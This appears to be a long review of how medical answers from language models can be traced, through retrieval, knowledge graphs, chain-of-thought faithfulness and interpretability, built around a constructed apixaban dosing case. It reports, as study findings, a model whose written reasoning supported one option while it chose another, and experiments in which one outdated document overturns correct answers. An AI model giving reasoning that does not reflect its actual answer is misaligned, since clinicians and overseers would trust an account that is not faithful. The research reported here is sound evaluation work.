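# Making medical answers from language models traceable: retrieved evidence and mechanistic interpretability

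## What it means to trace a medical answer

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text. Doctors ask them about doses and diagnoses, and patients ask about symptoms and prescriptions. The replies are fluent, but a reader often cannot tell whether a sentence rests on a current drug label, an old forum post or no particular source. An answer is traceable if a reader can follow it back to the evidence or computation that produced it. Researchers have proposed two kinds of tool for making answers traceable. Knowledge grounding ties an answer to retrieved documents, databases of medical facts or clinical rules. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal representations and computations that a neural network (the type of program a language model is) uses to produce its outputs.

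### How a language model produces an answer

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder, 2026) describes the two components that process these lists. Attention connects distant parts of the text, so that a lab value in the first line can affect a dose in the last. Multi-layer perceptrons then transform the output of attention. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a piece of text. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

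Each round therefore computes one quantity:

P(next token | text so far, weights)

The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Everything the model has learned about a drug is spread over many weights, with information from drug labels, textbooks and web pages blended together. Fuellen and colleagues point out that this knowledge stops growing when training ends, and that the training data mix peer-reviewed evidence with everything else. The "text so far" is the prompt plus whatever the model has already written, and it can include a document published this morning.

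A language model uses the prompt and its weights in the same calculation, which produces a single probability. When the model writes "2.5 mg", the text doesn't show whether the number came from a label in the prompt or from the weights. Citations have the same problem, because a model can write a reference the way it writes a dose, one likely token at a time. Fuellen and colleagues found that GPT-o1, an OpenAI model they chose in December 2024, often invented its references. It had no web search. Software around a model can instead attach links to real documents, which prevents invented references but doesn't show how, if at all, a document influenced the answer.

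### A constructed case

In a hypothetical case, an 84-year-old woman in the United States has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form and cause strokes. She weighs 58 kg. Her serum creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, is 1.9 mg/dL. She is not on dialysis and takes no interacting drugs. Her doctor asks a language model which anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots) she should take and at what dose. The model's answer is apixaban, 2.5 mg twice daily.

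The dose is easy to check against the drug's official label, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves. The April 2025 revision of the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban recommends 5 mg twice daily for most patients with this condition. The dose drops to 2.5 mg for patients with at least two of three characteristics, and she has all three: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more.

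The choice of drug takes more judgment. Doctors commonly estimate kidney function as creatinine clearance, using the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for women

For her this gives about 20 mL/min, which is severe impairment. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for dabigatran, a rival drug, still permits 75 mg twice daily at that level. But the kidneys clear about 80% of dabigatran and only about 27% of apixaban, according to the review *Next-Generation Anticoagulants*, so poor kidney function matters much more for dabigatran. In its Beers Criteria, a widely used guide to prescribing for older people, the American Geriatrics Society favors apixaban when kidney function is reduced, according to the summary *Beers Criteria for Inappropriate Medication Use in Older Adults* (2024). Warfarin, an older drug, is a weaker candidate because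 KDIGO, an international kidney-disease body, prefers the newer anticoagulants at her stage of disease in its 2024 guideline, according to the expert opinion *Additional Stroke Risk Factors Beyond the CHA2DS2-VA Score in Non-Valvular Atrial Fibrillation*.

So the answer is good in the United States. It would be wrong for the same woman in Australia, where the product information, Medsinfo's *Eliquis PI*, contraindicates apixaban below a clearance of 25 mL/min.

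### Four questions about one answer

We can ask whether a medical answer is correct, whether the cited source supports it, whether that source influenced it, and whether the written reasoning reflects the model's computation. As the example shows, a yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the others.

A cited source supports a claim if a competent reader of the source would conclude that the claim is true. Suppose the model's answer about atrial fibrillation is correct, but its citation links to the wrong paragraph of the apixaban label. The label also lists 2.5 mg twice daily for preventing another clot in patients who have already had at least six months of treatment for one in the leg or lung. A hurried doctor who clicks through to that paragraph would find the right drug, dose and frequency, but the paragraph doesn't support the answer because it isn't about atrial fibrillation.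 The dosing rules for the two uses differ. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient*, a review from October 2026, notes that an elderly, low-weight patient with kidney disease gets a reduced dose for stroke prevention and the full dose for a clot in the lung. A citation to the large clinical trials could also fail to support the correct answer, though less visibly, because phase 3 trials of these drugs excluded patients with clearances below 25 to 30 mL/min.

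A claim can also match its source and still be false because the source is out of date, and checking the citation against the source cannot catch this kind of error. Suppose the doctor then asks whether an antidote is available if the patient bleeds. The model answers that andexanet alfa is available and cites the April 2025 label, which lists it. But the manufacturer ended US sales on December 22, 2025, according to the FDA's *Update on the Safety of Andexxa by AstraZeneca* (2025). In the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit, 14.6% of the patients who received it developed clots, against 6.9% under usual care, and the FDA concluded that its risks outweighed its benefits. Prescribing guidance also goes out of date. The earlier summary *Beers Criteria for Inappropriate Medication Use in Older Patients* (2020) advised against dabigatran in older adults, while the 2024 summary includes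 it among the drugs to use instead of rivaroxaban.

A source influenced an answer if the answer would have been different without it. If the doctor's software puts the apixaban label in the prompt and the model recommends 2.5 mg, someone can test for influence by removing the label and asking again. The model may well still recommend 2.5 mg, because the dosing rule appears in many texts it could have learned from. In that case, the label supports the answer but did not influence it. This does not harm the current patient, but it matters when the evidence changes, because an answer that comes from the weights will not change when someone updates the label. A source can also influence a correct answer without supporting it. For example, including the paragraph about preventing repeat clots in the prompt might lead a model to recommend 2.5 mg when it would otherwise have recommended 5 mg.

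The last question is about the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before or with its answer. Suppose the model writes that the patient is over 80, weighs less than 60 kg and has a creatinine above 1.5 mg/dL, and therefore qualifies for the lower dose. A cardiologist would write the same thing. But the October 2026 review lists a clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min as a separate reason to reduce the dose, which the US label does not. Both rules give 2.5 mg for this woman, so we cannot tell from her case which rule, if either, determined the model's answer.

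Testing the model on a different patient can help show which rule it used. A woman of 76 who weighs 68 kg and has a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL meets only one of the label's three criteria, so her dose under the label is 5 mg. Her clearance is about 26 mL/min, so her dose under the other rule is 2.5 mg. If the model recommends 2.5 mg for her, it probably was not counting criteria for the first woman either, regardless of the explanation it wrote, though it may handle the two patients differently.

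Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The tidy count of criteria is highly plausible, but we don't know whether it is faithful until someone runs an experiment. Models learn from text in which clinicians justify their decisions, so we would expect them to write plausible justifications regardless of how they produced their answers.

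Faithfulness also does not guarantee a correct answer. For example, the prompt might contain the Australian product information, and the model might reason that a clearance of 20 is below the limit of 25, so the patient must not take apixaban. The source supports that conclusion and may have caused it, and the written reasoning may describe the computation exactly, but the advice is still wrong for a patient in Ohio.

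Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, make a related distinction between the outcome of reasoning and the process that leads to it, and find that most work on medical models focuses on the outcome. They also report that clinicians studied answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning, to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and found that the written reasoning sometimes supported one option while the model chose another. Readers can notice such a mismatch, but when the reasoning agrees with the answer, they can't tell from the text alone whether it helped produce that answer.

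### What each tool promises, and the access it needs

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. It is meant to give readers a document they can open, but that document shows only what material the model was given. Fuellen and colleagues expect retrieval to make outputs more current and traceable, but warn that they can still deviate from the retrieved text.

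A knowledge graph stores facts as linked pairs of entities, such as a drug and a disease it treats. It could provide a path of separate facts that a pharmacist can check one by one. How much the path explains the answer depends on whether ordinary software or the language model does the reasoning. If software applies the two-out-of-three rule and the model only puts the result into words, the dose does come from the path. Sim and Chen credit explicit rule-based systems with this kind of auditable reasoning. If the model only reads the path as part of its prompt, the same doubts apply about whether the path influenced the answer.

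Chains of thought may show some of a model's reasoning in plain language with no extra effort, because each step the model writes becomes part of the "text so far" and can shape what follows. But a written step may not have that effect. Sim and Chen mention Med-R1, a model for medical images, which answered more accurately when its developers trained it not to write out intermediate steps. This suggests that a model can, at least sometimes, reach its answers without the written steps.

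Mechanistic interpretability is meant to examine the model's computation directly. It could show whether the model represents a patient's kidney failure and whether changing that representation changes the recommended dose. Its methods include simple classifiers that detect concepts in the model's activations. Tracing the computation does not show that the answer is medically right, because a researcher could also trace a wrong dose through every layer.

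These methods require different levels of access. Some require only text. Others require control of the prompt, which is everything the model reads, including the retrieved passages that many products add without showing the user. Examining the model's internals requires its weights or a developer willing to run the test.

| Question | How to test it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | Compare it with current labels and guidelines for the patient's country | Text of the answer |
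| Does the source support it? | Read the cited passage beside the claim | Text of the answer and the source |
| Did the source influence it? | Remove or alter the source and ask again | Control of the prompt |
| Does the written reasoning reflect the computation? | Change the patient's details or the written steps and watch the answer | Control of the prompt, for indirect evidence |
| | Read and alter activations while the model runs | The model's weights |

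Sim and Chen sort existing evaluations into four groups that roughly follow these levels: scoring the final answer, grading the written rationale, challenging the model in dialogue, and examining internal signals. They use "mechanistic" mostly for scoring input words by their contribution to the output, which is narrower than mechanistic interpretability as defined above. Clinicians who grade a written chain of thought for coherence and completeness learn whether it is good medical reasoning, but not whether the model used it.

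### Who needs a trace, and for what

A clinician at the bedside may have a minute to check an answer. She needs the exact passage, with its date and the condition it applies to, next to the patient's age, weight and creatinine. She can judge for herself whether the passage supports the answer, and a diagram of the model's internals would only slow her down. The patient can open the same link, but he may not know that a paragraph about leg clots is the wrong one, so a plausible explanation is more likely to persuade him. A source in plain language that he can take to a pharmacist is probably more useful to him than any account of the model's reasoning.

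The hospital auditor arrives later, perhaps because the woman in the example has had a serious bleed. To reconstruct what happened, he needs records of the full prompt, the retrieved passages and their versions, the model version, and the answer. If the hospital kept them and the same model is still running, he can remove the label and ask again. If it kept only the answer, he can still judge whether the dose was right, but he can't find out what influenced the answer.

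Developers care less about the one patient than about how the model answers for many others. They want to know whether it counts the criteria or just reacts to the words "elderly" and "kidney", which would lead it to underdose many people. They usually have the model's weights, so they can examine its internals to find out, while a hospital renting access to a closed model cannot. A regulator mostly depends on what the developer provides. It has to decide whether a product gives clinicians enough information to review a recommendation for themselves, which is partly a legal question. A few well-chosen traces are not enough for that decision, because the regulator needs to know how often the traces are accurate across patients, drugs and model updates.

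## Retrieving evidence for a medical answer

In the basic version of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which is common in medicine, developers first choose a collection of documents, called the corpus. Software splits the documents into passages, turns the passages and the question into lists of numbers, and ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the question's. It then puts the top few passages in the prompt, and the model writes an answer with citations. A mistake at any step affects the steps after it, but the reader sees only the answer.

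### From a document collection to a prompt

A narrow corpus may lack the answer. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a corpus of 300 guidelines from the British guideline body NICE, which the developers split into 10,195 passages. If a corpus holds only British guidelines, it doesn't contain the FDA's label for apixaban, so it can't support the American dose for the 84-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation. A broad corpus lets in irrelevant material. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues searched 23.9 million articles from PubMed (the main index of biomedical literature), 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, 18 textbooks, the clinical reference work StatPearls and 723,000 guideline passages. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, their search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book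 character, and one model used them in its answer.

Developers must next choose where to split documents into passages. Larger passages carry more context but also more irrelevant text, while smaller ones are easier to find but may not make sense alone, according to *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026). For example, if a split in the apixaban label separates the sentence recommending 2.5 mg from the list of three criteria, the model could receive the dose without its conditions. Developers can reduce this risk by letting neighboring passages overlap, or by searching small passages and returning the larger block around each match.

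These choices have large effects. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions that guidelines don't cover, compares two ways of handling long documents. One search model's top five results included 57.9% of the relevant documents when the software kept only the first 512 tokens of each text, and 82.9% when it split the texts into overlapping passages. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* reports a smaller test that varied only the splitting method, using 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery. Fixed-length windows did worst. A method that chose where to split the text based on its meaning did best, though only half of its answers were fully accurate.

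Tables need special care because guidelines often put their recommendations in them. *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* describes a hepatitis C system whose developers rewrote drug-interaction tables as text lists. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes two indexes of the same European heart guidelines, including the 2024 one on atrial fibrillation. One index keeps each recommendation table whole, and the other splits it into smaller pieces. Splitting can help because a whole table may match many questions weakly, while a single row can match one question well. However, the row may lose the heading that specifies which patients it applies to.

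An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (3,072 of them in the hepatitis C system). It does the same to the question. The usual score for a question vector q and a passage vector p is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

The score is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Developers train embedding models to give related texts similar vectors, but a related passage may not contain the fact the doctor needs. For the woman in the example, the label's paragraph about preventing repeat clots would probably score well. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. It reliably finds passages that contain "apixaban" but can miss one that uses only the brand name.

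The software sorts the passages by score. Some systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each top-ranked passage and reorders them. Developers decide how many passages to give the language model, a number usually written k. If k is 16 and the right passage ranks fortieth, the language model doesn't receive it. Raising k brings in more of the needed facts but also more irrelevant text.

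Even when the prompt contains the right passage, the model can fail to use it, cite a different one, or generate a reference from its weights instead of the prompt. Researchers can't tell from a wrong answer alone which step failed, so they have to check each step.

### How much evidence reaches the answer

In the latest version of their study, Kim and colleagues did this with 200 questions. Half came from patients on an online consultation service and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question they listed the facts that an adequate answer must contain, 1,924 in all. Clinicians provided the lists for the patient questions, and OpenAI's model GPT-4o extracted the facts for the exam questions from explanations that experts had written. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, then answered every question with and without the top 16 passages, giving 800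 answers.

Eighteen annotators made 80,482 judgments. Nine medical students compared every passage with every essential fact for its question (30,784 judgments) and matched the models' references to the passages (26,032). Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether each statement in the answers was factual (15,970) and whether the answers contained the essential facts (7,696). They didn't know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. Agreement between annotators was high for matching references but only moderate for factuality (0.512 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

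Two measures describe the search:

Precision = relevant passages among the top 16 ÷ 16

Coverage = essential facts that at least one of the 16 passages supports ÷ all essential facts for the question

A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one essential fact. Average precision was 21.8%, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages was relevant. Coverage averaged 40.7% and was higher for patient questions (53.6%) than for exam questions (27.8%). An exam question describes a patient, and the evidence needed for the diagnosis may not resemble that description.

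For GPT-4o, the 16 retrieved passages thus included about 3.5 relevant ones per question. It cited 48.5% of those, or about 1.7. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant, so it must have cited about four per question. The passages it cited covered 30.6% of the essential facts. If an adequate answer needs ten facts, the retrieved passages covered about four of them and the cited passages about three.

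| Average per question | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Relevant passages in the prompt | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Retrieved passages cited | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Relevant passages cited | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Essential facts covered by the prompt | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Essential facts covered by cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |

Both models also cited sources outside the retrieved passages. These made up 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers checked a sample of these outside references by hand and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

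The answers got slightly worse with retrieval. The share of GPT-4o's answers containing only factual statements fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, a net loss of 12 answers out of 200. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of individual statements that were factual fell by less than two points for each model. Coverage of the essential facts fell by 5.3 points for Llama and 0.3 for GPT-4o. On all 308 exam questions in the source dataset, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama. GPT-4o's losses are small, so it is safer to conclude only that basic retrieval didn't help it.

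The annotations also suggest how retrieval can do harm. Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, at 97.1% against 95.2%, but it made some similar errors. For example, it called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used 400 mg without examining whether that dose was safe. With retrieval, Llama also left out facts it could state on its own. When the search found no support for essential facts, its coverage of them fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it. When Llama did cite supporting evidence, coverage rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. This doesn't prove that the evidence caused the improvement, because a model that cites a passage is also likely to state what it says.

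Both models date from 2024, so the figures for citing and writing may not hold for current models. The search figures depend less on the models' age because the software searched with the original question. A newer model in the same pipeline would have received the same 16 passages, including the same 3.5 relevant ones.

### Better queries and a filter

Kim and colleagues then tested two repairs. To improve the search, they used query reformulation. They had the model draft an answer without any documents, removed the references, and used the draft's reasoning and answer as the search query. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, a draft might mention "reduced dose", "creatinine" and "body weight" even if the doctor's question didn't, and those terms are closer to the label's wording. The model then wrote its final answer from the original question and the new passages.

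The second repair was an evidence filter. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the annotators' judgments of 3,200 question–passage pairs to identify passages that contained supporting evidence. The filter screened the top 256 passages and removed those it didn't accept. If none remained, the model generating the answer used no documents. The filter's F1 score, which combines the share of accepted passages that were relevant with the share of relevant passages it accepted, was only 0.62 out of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.44 on the same task without special training.

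The researchers tested the combination on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and on 1,278 cases from the *JAMA* journals. They raised the maximum number of passages to 32. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and lists the models in order of their benchmark score without retrieval.

| Model | Benchmarks: no RAG | Basic RAG | With both repairs | *JAMA* cases: no RAG | Basic RAG | With both repairs |
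|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 | – | – | – |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 | – | – | – |
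| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

The repaired pipeline beat basic RAG for every model. On the benchmarks, the filter alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 3.9 points over no retrieval, query reformulation alone raised it by 4.8, and the two together raised it by 6.6. On 2,019 dermatology records from Yale's hospitals, the same model's first diagnosis was right 10.5 percentage points more often with the repaired pipeline than without retrieval. Dermatologists reviewed 40 of those cases without knowing which method produced each list of diagnoses. The model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases, with or without retrieval.

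The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with the repaired pipeline than with no retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what common medical texts contain and benchmarks test, so a good passage adds little, while a misleading one can still cause errors. The scores without retrieval are consistent with this explanation. GPT-5.4 answered 82.5% of the benchmark questions correctly by itself, so retrieval could correct at most 17.5% of its answers and could make any of the others wrong. Llama-3.1-8B got 46.1% wrong by itself, which left more for retrieval to correct. These benchmarks rarely test what retrieval should be best at supplying, such as a guideline from last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's record. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5.4 needs a document to report that US sales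 of andexanet alfa have ended.

The repaired search still returned many irrelevant passages. In 27 *JAMA* cases that annotators checked, the share of cited passages that were relevant rose only from 49.0% to 63.7%. Query reformulation also depends on a good first guess. In one child's case, the model's draft favored parvovirus infection, so the search focused on that diagnosis and found no evidence for the correct one, ehrlichiosis.

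### Limiting the search to trusted sites

Developers can also improve the evidence by limiting the search to chosen sources, which is called whitelisting. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three versions of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant that answers from web pages. The researchers wrote 130 questions from American Academy of Neurology guidelines and asked each one four times with the open web and four times with only the academy's site and its journals. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which setup had produced them.

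Whitelisting raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the basic version, Sonar, from 80% to 88% for Sonar-Pro, and from 81% to 89% for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians that searches only biomedical literature, scored 82%. When Sonar searched the open web, citing at least one nonprofessional page, such as a blog or news site, halved its odds of a better grade. Source quality did not significantly affect Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's grades, although whitelisting still improved them. For the two stronger versions, most of the gain came from partly correct answers becoming correct, and the rate of plainly wrong answers hardly changed.

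The questions came from the same guidelines that the whitelist pointed to, so the software was searching where the answers were known to be. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this and propose pairing the American questions with European sources as a tougher test. Clinicians rarely know in advance which site has the answer. Kim and colleagues found that restricting the search to textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines reduced accuracy on the *JAMA* cases, and that only the full mixed corpus helped on every type of question. Whitelisting seems best suited to questions that a known authority has settled, such as the apixaban dose for a patient in the United States.

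### Outdated, retracted and conflicting documents

Trusted sites also hold outdated documents. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, 87 of them in medicine. They took questions that a model answered correctly by itself, added one outdated document to the prompt, and counted how often the answer became wrong. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document over the model's own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Many RAG prompts contain such an instruction because developers want answers to come from the documents.

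Newer models are vulnerable too. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. The paper's main text does not specify whether that prompt included the instruction to follow the document, so the result may come from the harsher condition, in which it did.

Adding dates did little by itself. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old document twice, once with a current date on which its advice still applied and once with a later date. The models mostly failed to change their answers. When they also told the models when the advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 47 to 50, depending on the format. A system that retrieves the April 2025 apixaban label should therefore tell the model when US sales of andexanet alfa ended, not only when the label was issued. Ranking newer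 documents higher cut the errors by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list.

A journal can also retract a paper, which means withdrawing it because its findings are unreliable. Journals issued first retraction notices for 13,210 papers in 2023, more than in any earlier year, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026). *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training language models, contained about 48% of the retracted health and biology papers searched for. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A search index built from the same files could therefore return retracted papers without any sign that they had been retracted.

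A language model is unlikely to recognize that a retrieved paper has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. Each model misclassified the article as not retracted in more than 80% of cases. Ordinary software can do much better by looking papers up. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports a separate test in which OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. Medical systems should run this check before a passage enters the prompt, since it takes little effort.

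Valid papers can also disagree. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five small or older models six standard questions about each of a large set of Australian medicines and supplied PubMed abstracts as evidence. All five models' answers overlapped less with the official patient leaflets when the models received the most contradictory abstracts than when they received those the search ranked highest. However, for several models, most of that drop also appeared with the least contradictory abstracts. For Mixtral, one of the larger models, the word-overlap score was 0.163 with the highest-ranked abstracts, 0.140 with the least contradictory and 0.131 with the most contradictory. Losing relevant passages may therefore have mattered more than the contradictions, and word overlap is a crude measure of whether an answer is right.

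### Searching more than once

In the pipelines described so far, the software searches once. In an agent, the model decides what to do next, including whether to search again. The prompts in *FaithMed* (2026) show the basic loop. At each turn, the model must write either a search query or a final answer, and it must not make up search results. If the model writes a query, the software runs it, adds the results to the prompt and gives the model another turn.

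*SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) gives the same model three roles. First, it picks out the patient's key details and writes a query. Next, it reads the results, decides whether they are sufficient, and writes up to three new queries about whatever is missing. Finally, it weighs the evidence and answers. One test case was a man who developed pneumonia on his seventh day in hospital. With a single search, the model retrieved general facts about pneumonia and chose the most common cause outside hospitals. With SEMA-RAG, it identified that the first results didn't distinguish infections by length of stay, searched for that information, and correctly chose *Staphylococcus aureus*.

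Across five models and five benchmarks, the method scored an average of 6.46 points above the best competing method. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, accuracy rose from 77.1% with one standard search to 90.0% with the full agent. Without repeated searching, the agent scored 83.6%, so about half of the gain came from the other two roles. Most of the benefit of repeated searching came within two rounds. The agent used nearly nine times as much text per question as a single search and took 9.5 seconds instead of 3.2.

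*From Conflict to Consensus* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches when a model's draft answers disagree. The model writes eight drafts, the system turns the conflicts between them into queries, and the process repeats until the drafts agree or it reaches a limit. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by 6.8 points over the plain model, Qwen3-8B. Revising the drafts without any documents accounted for 3.3 of those points, retrieval for 1.9, and putting the best drafts first for 1.6. Most of the improvement came from the extra reasoning, so the higher score is a poor measure of how good the evidence was. The gains leveled off after about four rounds. On the hardest benchmark, each question took 71 seconds, compared with 6 for the plain model.

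An agent's searches can also be traced. The system built by Huang and colleagues saves the queries and documents from every round, so a hospital auditor could see what the model searched for and when it decided to stop. The decision to stop is a new source of error. Huang and colleagues warn that the model may still judge its evidence sufficient when the corpus is missing a document or holds an outdated one.

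Repeated searching may be most useful in patient records, which medical training data cannot replace. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) compares giving models prepared evidence about a patient with letting them search the raw record for up to 200 rounds. The strongest models tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gained the most from searching. The older Claude Opus 4.6 gained 5.1 points on one part of the benchmark, and two other models' gains were not statistically significant. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, shows the clearest benefit on tasks that require evidence from across a long record. Smaller models sometimes did worse after many rounds of searching, even when the evidence they needed was available.

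## Tying answers to knowledge graphs and clinical rules

Even when a search finds the right passage, the language model still has to pick out the relevant fact, connect it to the patient and draw a conclusion. Developers can shift some of that work to ordinary software by storing medical knowledge as linked facts or explicit rules, which they use alongside retrieved text or in place of it.

### Ontologies, graphs and paths

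A medical ontology is a vocabulary that gives each concept a code and records how concepts relate. SNOMED CT covers the findings, diseases and procedures that clinicians enter in patient records. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) groups diagnoses under codes that hospitals use for statistics and billing. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links synonyms across more than 200 vocabularies, so software can treat "AF" and "atrial fibrillation" as one concept. Its 2025 version holds 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships, according to *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

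In a knowledge graph, two linked entities and the relation between them form a triple, and a path is a chain of triples. For the 84-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, a graph might contain these two (constructed) paths:

atrial fibrillation → raises the risk of → stroke ← lowers the risk of ← apixaban

kidney disease → slows → clearance by the kidneys → removes part of → apixaban

The paths show why the drug helps and why her kidneys matter, but they don't contain the dose. The dose depends on three measurements, three cutoffs and a count, which a single triple can't represent.

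### From a question to a path

*MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline, built around GPT-4o. The model first lists the medical entities in a question. For each entity, an embedding model then ranks the closest entries in PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. The software uses an exact match if there is one, or else the closest entry with a similarity above 0.85. If there is neither, GPT-4o chooses from the candidates. The software then finds the shortest paths between each entity in the question and each entity in the answer, and GPT-4o keeps up to three relevant paths per pair. One path linked difficulty walking to ataxia (poor coordination), and ataxia to medulloblastoma, a brain tumor.

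This search needs the correct answer as its endpoint, so it works only for preparing training data. A system in use has to search outward from the question. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested two ways of doing this. One fetched facts a single link away from the best-matching entries. In the other, GPT-4.1 wrote database queries that could follow several links, and corrected them if they failed. *Medical Graph RAG* (2024) describes adding sources to the graph by linking a user's documents to medical papers and dictionary definitions, so that a reader can open a source for each entity.

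### Giving the paths to the model

The simplest way to use a path is to put it in the prompt. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested this with four OpenAI models on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Neither search method changed any model's accuracy by more than 3.4 percentage points, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% without search and 92.0% with the written queries, even though 82% of those queries returned results.

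The researchers then invented drugs and diseases, put them in a graph and asked the models about them. Without the graph, all four models scored 21% to 23%, about what guessing would give. With it, they scored 99% to 100%. Both researchers list addresses at the company that makes the graph software, so the lack of benefit on real exam questions is the more persuasive result. Real drugs that were newly approved were a poor test, because the models could often guess a drug's use from its name. Without any graph, they correctly answered about 84% of questions on 13 drugs approved in 2026.

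A system could therefore show a correct path beside a correct answer that the model would have given anyway. The path would support the answer without having influenced it. Even a higher score doesn't prove that the graph's facts mattered. *GraphDx* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing patients step by step, tested replacing the real graph with a summary that the model made up from the conversation. The diagnostic score was 7.51 without a graph, 8.00 with the made-up summary and 8.39 with real graph facts. More than half of the gain appeared without any outside knowledge, although the scores varied too much to estimate that share precisely.

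Supplying wrong facts tests more directly whether a model uses its graph. *PathKGen* (2026) reports that a model for describing tissue slides became much less precise when given graph knowledge about the wrong tissue type, so that model does use its graph. However, in *MedCoG* (2026), adding graph paths to every question lowered accuracy on several datasets. Its developers attribute the drop to irrelevant paths.

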